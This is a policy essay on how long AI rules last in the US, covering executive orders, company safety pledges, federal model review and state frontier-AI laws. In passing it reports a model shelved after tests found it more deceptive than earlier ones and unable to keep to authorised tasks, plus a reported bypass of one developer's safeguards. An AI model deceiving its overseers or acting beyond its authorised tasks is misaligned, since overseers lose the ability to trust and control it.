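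The larger objection to binding is that the industry will ask for a weaker rule in exchange. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the open version would prevent 100 accidents a year and has a 50% chance of surviving, while the bargained version would prevent 40 and has a 90% chance. The expected benefit is 100 × 0.5 = 50 accidents prevented a year for the open version and 40 × 0.9 = 36 for the bargained one, so choosing on survival alone would pick the worse rule. The bargained version would have to prevent more than about 56 accidents a year to come out ahead.

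Public input could help with this problem, since people outside the industry can object when a bargain gives away too much. States and health groups objected to the 2015 draft of the chemicals law and won back some state powers. The best arrangement may therefore be a bargain that outsiders can see and dispute before it becomes final, although the drug industry's preference for private talks suggests that firms won't always agree to this. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, which makes a bargain easier to reach than it would be with thousands of workshops, but a new developer could enter the market without having accepted the bargain.

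### Lasting without going stale

Firms comply better with a rule they expect to last. Maltzman and Shipan note that a rational firm won't spend money on complying with a law it expects Congress to rescind or revise soon. Similarly, Jordan and Moore describe in *UK climate policy* how repeated changes to EU rules on emissions trading, cars and biofuels weakened investors' confidence. But a rule that nobody can change is likely to drift from its purpose as circumstances change.

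Review clauses and sunset clauses are two ways to handle this tension. If lawmakers do nothing, a rule with a review clause continues, while a rule with a sunset clause ends. A sunset suits a measure that its most powerful participants want to keep, such as the user fees, because they all have to come back and renew it. A sunset is dangerous for a rule that an industry opposes, because the industry can end the rule just by delaying the vote. Congress deliberately used this effect against the old airline regulator. A five-year sunset would also force a vote during the decade when American laws and programmes seem most vulnerable.

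The EU has mostly preferred reviews. Its emissions trading law, which makes companies hold permits for their pollution, included a planned review that led to a revised law in 2009. The EU later added a reserve that automatically adjusts the supply of permits, so lawmakers don't have to reopen the law each time demand changes. Jordan and Moore use the term "active durability" for the general approach of keeping a long-term goal while revising the policies used to reach it. This approach has kept the system in place, but for most of that time the price of permits was too low to cut emissions deeply.

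Revising a rule can also save it. The American pension law of 1935 collected taxes from 1937 but would have paid no monthly pensions until 1942, and it was losing support to a rival scheme that promised immediate payments. In 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940, raised them and covered more people. The programme became one of the most popular in the country. Lawmakers could similarly set a fixed aim for an AI rule, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and let officials update the tests.

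### What to check in each AI case

Besides asking who took part in writing an AI rule, it helps to ask:

- Who could undo it, by what steps, and how quickly?
- Did its makers clearly have the legal power to adopt it?
- Has control of the government changed since then, and did the winners campaign against this rule in particular?
- What have companies already spent on complying, and would repeal help their competitors?
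- Do its opponents still have a committee, court or agency where they can try again?
- Could companies evade it without anyone noticing?
- How much attention did it attract, and did that attention come before or after the consultation?
- Does it require anything that companies were not already doing?
- If it has a review or expiry date, who gains if nobody acts?

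## Have AI rules set by presidents and companies lasted?

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023 without publishing a draft for comment, and Donald Trump revoked it the same way on 20 January 2025, after one year and 82 days. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national security, to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and share their safety test results. No model had crossed the reporting threshold before the revocation, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article.

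The order had little political or legal protection. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, and Google and Meta had called for replacing it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation on the reporting duty and took public comments. Once finished, the regulation would have taken more than a signature to undo, but the department did not finish it before Biden left office.

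### A framework that nobody has to follow

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but can't enforce them, worked much more openly on its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had asked for by statute. Starting in July 2021, NIST invited suggestions, held three workshops, published two drafts and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The version it released in January 2023 describes the qualities of a trustworthy AI system and advises organisations on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks.

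NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) outlasted the change of president, but in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST still describes a revised version as in progress on its web page for the framework. The White House ordered the cuts even though hundreds of commenters had contributed to the original.

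The framework's voluntary nature explains its survival better than its openness does. It didn't require any company to spend money, so none had much reason to lobby against it. The US AI Safety Institute was also voluntary, testing models under agreements with their developers, and it survived even though the Biden administration set it up in 2023 without public comment. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed up Google, Microsoft and xAI.

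A document can survive because it is voluntary and still go unused. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two earlier voluntary American frameworks that drew on outside groups. NIST published the first, on cybersecurity, in 2014. Officials reorganised federal agencies' annual security audits around it in 2016, and a 2017 presidential order gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were applying it. Agencies that did badly risked their technology budgets. Government contractors followed, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that used recognised security standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

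The second framework, the Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, failed. In 2015, industry attacked a draft law to make it enforceable because it thought the law would block innovation, while consumer groups thought it was full of loopholes. The draft never found a sponsor in Congress. Liu argues that the government could press its own agencies and suppliers to adopt the cybersecurity framework, but had no such power over the companies that collect personal data. Liu compares only two cases, but the comparison suggests that a voluntary framework becomes established when an organization that has money to spend starts to require it. That could happen with AI, since federal agencies buy a lot of it.

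### The chip rule that lasted four months

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. It let eighteen close allies buy almost freely, kept China and other rivals shut out, and capped sales to most of the rest of the world. The department made it an interim final rule and allowed 120 days for comments afterward, which it could do because export control law exempts such rules from notice and comment.

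Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, attacked the rule publicly, and governments in the capped group resented their status. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. Most companies would have had to comply from 15 May, which was also the last day for comments. The department could abandon the rule quickly because of the same exemption that had let it issue the rule quickly under the previous administration.

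Some rules made with narrow participation have lasted. In October 2022, the same department limited chip sales to China, also without taking public comment first. Those limits survived the change of president because both parties broadly supported them, although Trump later allowed sales of some more powerful chips. The 2025 rule had no such support, and the Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office.

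### The order Trump pulled hours before signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the hacking abilities of its new model, Mythos, posed serious security risks. Officials who had dismissed Biden's approach began drafting an order on federal review of models. The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

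The draft was mild. Most of it concerned the government's own cyber defences, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Developers could choose to show the government a powerful model up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and a clause ruled out compulsory licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the draft signed, and OpenAI supported it.

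*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that three men intervened overnight: Elon Musk, who runs xAI, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down. The accounts of these calls come largely from unnamed officials, so it is unclear how much each call mattered. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of Trump's movement had urged him to make testing compulsory.

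Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, without a ceremony. The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had complained that the longer period would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The link between their private request and the changed clause is unusually clear.

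The shorter period also makes the work more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an analyst who counted six new models in three months. At that rate, the government would have an average of six models under review at once if each review took three months, and two if each took one month, though each model would then get a third of the scrutiny.

### How federal review works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out a staged process. Security agencies develop a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials and developers then design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose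 which partners get access next.

The government went much further almost immediately. In June Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and the administration imposed export controls on the models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both models offline. On 26 June OpenAI said that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The intelligence firm Stratfor reports that on the same day the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users.

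OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July after further talks. Its CEO, Sam Altman, called the process productive, while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* quotes a source who thought a shared way of grading such weaknesses might have made the export controls on Anthropic unnecessary. Biden's order had required companies to share test results on this kind of weakness, but Trump had scrapped that requirement. The problem remained after the repeal, so the government had to rebuild part of the old system during an emergency.

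Officials finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nvidia staff joined the meetings that followed, but uninvited companies could not find out what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that groups on the left and right want the text published. In November the administration declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

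The testing centre has also become less open. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff now report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

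Executive Order 14409 has been in force for six months, and the largest developers have cooperated with it. Their cooperation is weak evidence of the order's legitimacy, because the export controls on Anthropic had already shown every company what might happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Outsiders can't read the framework, so they can't tell whether companies are obeying it. Legally, the order is as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

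But its secret benchmark may outlast it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a stronger basis for model review than anything in Biden's order. A later government that wanted compulsory testing could take over the benchmark and the staff who run it.

### What companies promised

Companies have also made rules for themselves. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary pledges to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and publish what their systems could and could not do. Nine more companies signed later. The pledges were to last until regulation covered the same issues. That has mostly not happened in the United States, so nobody has formally withdrawn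 them.

Compliance was patchy. According to *Three Calls*, researchers who scored the sixteen companies two years later gave them an average of 52%, and eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. The researchers relied on public information, so a firm with good but undisclosed security would have scored badly. The lack of disclosure is still a failing, because outsiders could not rely on the firm's promise. The newsletter also quotes Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy scholar at Berkeley, as saying that companies are "writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

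At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and agreed to publish safety policies by the next summit, in February 2025. The policies would state what level of risk the companies considered intolerable and how they would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. About a dozen had published a policy by the end of 2025. Some were late, including xAI, which issued a draft at the deadline and promised a final version within three months but took six. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

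Several companies then loosened their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped formally tracking persuasion as a danger. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it said it would announce any change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Its leaders told *Time* that one company stopping would not help while competitors raced ahead.

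Both companies gave competition as the reason, and a policy with this kind of escape clause is fragile. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping to a standard. If they ignore one another, an average of 4.5 will keep to it. If each drops the standard as soon as any other does, either all five keep to it or none does, and the average falls to about 3. OpenAI's conditions make its clause less drastic, but the example shows why promises that depend on rivals need someone to enforce the rivals' promises. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, which at first had no sanctions, had the same weakness.

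The politics around the companies also changed, and their public promises became less valuable once regulation no longer looked likely. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that regulation was essential with OpenAI's lobbying against a modest safety provision fifteen months later.

### When companies held to their standards

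In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported. The *Wall Street Journal* found that it had been more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the release while its rivals were launching models every few weeks. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

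This is strong evidence that a standard written by a few people inside a company can bind that company even when complying is expensive. It is less clear why the standard held, because fear of the government's reaction may have mattered as much as the written policy. OpenAI's agents had been involved in several public incidents that year, and Altman had said in July that weak safety claims would make the world "uncomfortable very fast".

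Anthropic also kept a burdensome promise in May 2025. Its policy called for stronger safeguards once a model might help a novice make biological weapons. The company could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with those safeguards even though it had not shown that they were necessary. Eight days earlier, however, it had used its control over the policy to narrow the security standard for such models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

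Outside review is one way to make that visible. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

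Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes the acceleration or expects it. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The statement appeared in a filing for its stock market launch, where a false claim can lead to lawsuits, so it carries legal weight that the policy lacks.

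Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its review, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. But METR could still publish a conclusion less flattering than the company's own. Anthropic had let in a reviewer it could have refused, much as the consulted factories in Vietnam let in the auditors.

### The case for writing AI rules in a small group

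Supporters of narrow rulemaking can point first to its speed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and a federal review framework existed by August. A conventional EPA rule took about three years. At two releases a month, developers would release some 70 models in that time, so a rule on any one of them would be out of date before it took effect.

But acting hastily without preparation causes problems too. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done no groundwork and hired no experts. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", a remark that PYMNTS repeats. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that a government with no settled process would overreach in a crisis, and the export controls on Anthropic followed within weeks. An agency can also act quickly and take comments afterwards,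 provided it reads them before deciding whether to keep the rule. The department could not have done this with the chip rule, which it abandoned before the comment period closed.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some parts of the system than for others. If the government published its cyber test, developers could train models to score well on it and attackers could learn which abilities worried officials. Companies also need to know that reviewers will not leak an unreleased model. These concerns don't explain why the rules on who is covered, how long reviews take and who counts as a trusted partner are also secret. The president's order classified the test but not the framework. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that a secret framework prevents outsiders from learning how officials reach their decisions.

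An agency can consult openly on a sensitive subject. In November 2026, for example, NIST (2026) published a draft guide to attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and invited anyone to comment until 18 December.

A few companies also know far more than the government about what their models can do. The testing centre had a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it would need $84 million a year to carry out the White House's own plan. Fewer than 1% of people with a doctorate in AI go into government. Officials who write rules without the developers could easily repeat the mistake of the Vietnamese committee that had no chemist.

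But the government can consult developers without leaving everyone else out. The EPA also depended on industry for data on air toxics, and most of the changes it made after taking comments weakened its rules. The firms that commented on the AI framework compete with the ones that have not seen it. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start, and Semafor points out that companies that weren't briefed would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

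The strongest argument for small groups may be that they include the people who can wreck a rule. The chip rule went ahead over Nvidia's objections and lasted four months. Executive Order 14409 went ahead after officials shortened the review period that industry disliked, and it is still in force. If that is why it has lasted, its survival depends on keeping the same few companies content, and which companies matter can change within a year. It also depends on the president. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, urged Congress to authorise the testing centre in law and protect it from political turnover. Members of Congress have drafted bills on AI testing, but for now the centre's work rests on agreements that either side can end.

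## Are state AI laws surviving federal and industry pressure?

Colorado, California and New York passed the best-known American AI laws in 2024 and 2025, and so far only Colorado has repealed its law. A president can't revoke a state law alone, so the federal government must win in court or get Congress to preempt it. It has tried both since 2025, while AI companies have lobbied the states directly.

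### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. As first written, it would have required developers to test such models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm.

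The legislature debated SB 1047 in public hearings, where its critics spoke. In August, Wiener accepted amendments, several of them requested by Anthropic, which then cautiously supported the bill. OpenAI, Meta and most of the industry's trade groups still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California. The bill passed easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the most advanced models could give the public a false sense of security.

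Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their group published a draft report in March 2025. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), lists 24 people who reviewed the draft. Most were university scholars, and none was listed as working for an AI company.

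Anyone could comment on the draft report. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* reports that more than a hundred comments came from civil society groups, AI developers, academics and individuals, and that most supported more transparency and independent oversight. Companies asked for clear standards and warned against discouraging open-source development. Civil society groups wanted more attention to lost jobs, surveillance and equity, but the final report explicitly leaves out AI's effects on work.

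Wiener's new bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 mainly as whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. After the report recommended more disclosure, Wiener added transparency duties to match its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

Most of SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but their models don't have to pass a test before release.

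### Why the second bill became law

The difference in the bills' content probably mattered most. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, while SB 53 makes companies publish their safety plans and follow them. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 turned developers' voluntary commitments into law, so the leading companies were already doing much of what it required.

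Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain why he later signed SB 53, which also focuses on the most advanced models and exempts smaller developers from most of its requirements.

The weaker bill drew support from some AI companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with federal rules. But KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the opponents. The companies with the most obligations under the law were more supportive than the broader business associations.

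The industry tended to win when it disagreed with the experts. The report called third-party evaluation a key instrument, and an earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote. More than 20 advocacy groups still backed the final bill, and Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) notes that it had support from both parties in the legislature.

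The consultation may have helped in a narrower way, by committing Newsom. He had already vetoed SB 1047, and he would have found it awkward to veto a second bill built on advice he had requested. Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to Governor Newsom's office (2025). Process, content and consent all changed between the two bills, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one. But Newsom probably would not have signed the text of SB 1047 after any number of public comments, and he might have signed SB 53 without them.

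SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this. The dispute shows how a disclosure law lets outsiders compare what a company published with what it did.

### New York reached a similar law in private

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly proposed replacing most of the bill with text from California's law. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did the following year. New York governors often sign bills on this condition.

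The amended law does not ban releasing dangerous models, and its fines are a tenth of the original amounts. It is still stricter than California's law in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it gives developers less time to report incidents and requires the largest ones to keep the state informed about their ownership. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

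New York's governor and legislative leaders settled these changes in private talks, yet the resulting law is much like California's. This suggests that what the governor and the leading developers would accept mattered more than whether the public could comment. But New York borrowed California's text, so it benefited indirectly from California's consultation.

Illinois lawmakers passed a third law of this type, SB 315, in May 2026. The table compares the three laws with a federal draft that two members of Congress released in June.

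| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315, as passed | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation, counted daily |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months, by licensed auditors |

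### Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI used in decisions about jobs, health care, housing and similar matters, whatever the size of the model. The law required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' effects. Legislators introduced it in April 2024 and passed it within a month. Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

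Colorado's legislature spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the state's AI law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). For most of that time, legislators could agree only to delay it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* records that the starting date moved from February to 30 June 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI then sued on 9 April 2026. It claimed that the law forced companies to speak and burdened their speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. This was the federal government's first court challenge to a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department argued that a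 duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would push companies to discriminate by race and sex. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, the consultancy Enterprise DNA reports.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May. Companies will have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable outcomes and offer human review. The new law drops the duty of care and yearly impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the law limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or contracted for. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's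 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

This is a rollback, and the new, weaker law had more consultation behind it than the old one. Polis convened the working group that produced the new law, according to Compliance Hub (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more protection for consumers and groups worried about costs. That broader agreement may make it last longer than the old law.

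The lawsuits probably hastened the repeal of Colorado's 2024 AI law but did not cause it, since legislators had been trying to change the law from the start. The governor's reluctance was the more basic weakness. Companies also had two years to argue against the law before anyone in Colorado could benefit from it. By contrast, California's SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it.

### Congress and the president against the states

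In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited AI models or systems. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the plan "too blunt". He asked for federal disclosure rules instead.

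Senators tried a five-year version, but that compromise failed too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. There was less opposition than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main Senate champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

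In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress. His executive order told the attorney general to set up a group to sue states over their AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list state laws that conflicted with federal policy. The order named only Colorado's law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In a memo of 9 January, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general announced the group and complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

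The order does not cancel any state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer a law, the Justice Department must then sue, and a judge must agree to block it. The equal protection argument used in Colorado would be hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither depends on a duty to prevent discrimination. The forced-speech argument is a more serious threat to laws that require companies to publish information. xAI has used it against AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, but a judge refused to block the law and xAI has appealed.

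### How comments changed a federal bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews of new models. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. They invited comments before formally introducing it, and said that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

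For three years, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still have regulated how people sell and use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws, but the sponsors' explanation is more reliable.

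A commission of House Democrats, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft on the day it appeared. The commission had spent months talking to companies, unions, academics and campaign groups, and said many of them shared its position. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) also lists the union federation AFL-CIO, the civil liberties group ACLU and the AI safety campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) as opponents of the draft's preemption clause. ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that the draft turned the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, wanted preemption but preferred to wait for a bill from the committee in charge.

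Bipartisan backing therefore did little for the draft when others who had a claim to be consulted felt they had not agreed to it. Lieu made the same point when he told Roll Call that lawmakers "have to build a consensus".

The sponsors then spent seven weeks on feedback and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would make the biggest developers publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors, and it would create an under secretary of Commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) adds that state attorneys general could choose to receive companies' incident reports. The bill would preempt state law only on the catastrophic risks it regulates, leaving states free to act on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing.

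Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, but it now called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)". This account comes from Lori Trahan's office, in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)*. The office had good reason to present the change as proof that it had listened, but the group did move from opposition to support. This is one of the clearest examples in AI policy of a specific objection leading to a changed clause and then to the objector's support. ARI was less satisfied in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

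The narrower clause protected state laws on frontier AI much less than it protected other state laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all address catastrophic risk, and Jay Obernolte's office promises a uniform national standard on that subject in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Commenters saved the state laws that most of them cared about, but the frontier laws could still be preempted.

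### The drafts that the public could not read

By September, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

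The senators had not published the bill's text. Reuters relied partly on a lobbyist involved in the talks, so at least one outside interest knew things about the bill that voters and state officials had to learn from the press. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

AI companies were also writing bills. In October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, auditors would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic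 admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The leak let outsiders object to the draft, which the company had not planned to let them do, at least not yet.

Anthropic's draft is consistent with its endorsement of SB 53 a year earlier. When the company praised the California law, its head of policy, Jack Clark, also told KQED that "federal standards remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". OpenAI had likewise welcomed SB 53 as a step towards federal rules. Both companies had accepted the law's content without promising to keep it at state level.

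### What the midterms changed

The industry spent heavily before the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favoured light national rules. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set aside $65 million for state races. Anthropic instead gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

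Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the safety groups well, though AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local contests. A party that wins by wide margins carries many candidates with it, so the result is a weak test of how much AI money can influence elections.

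Bills that haven't passed by the time the new Congress takes over in January 2027, including the FRONTIER Act, will have to start again. Lieu's commission had promised Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, its own plan by the end of 2026, and its objection to the June draft suggests that the plan will be more protective of state laws. But Trump can veto any bill, and he wants the states overruled. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

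The most likely compromise would give Democrats stronger safety duties and Republicans some preemption, much like the 2016 compromise on chemicals. That law let states keep their existing restrictions, whereas the June draft on AI would have stopped states from "continuing in effect" the laws they already had.

### What has protected the state laws so far

Opposition from state officials did the most to preserve states' power to regulate AI in 2025. Republican governors and attorneys general, whose own authority was at stake, gave senators of both parties a reason to vote against the moratorium. They were also defending laws on child safety, fraud and privacy, which have many more supporters than rules about frontier models do.

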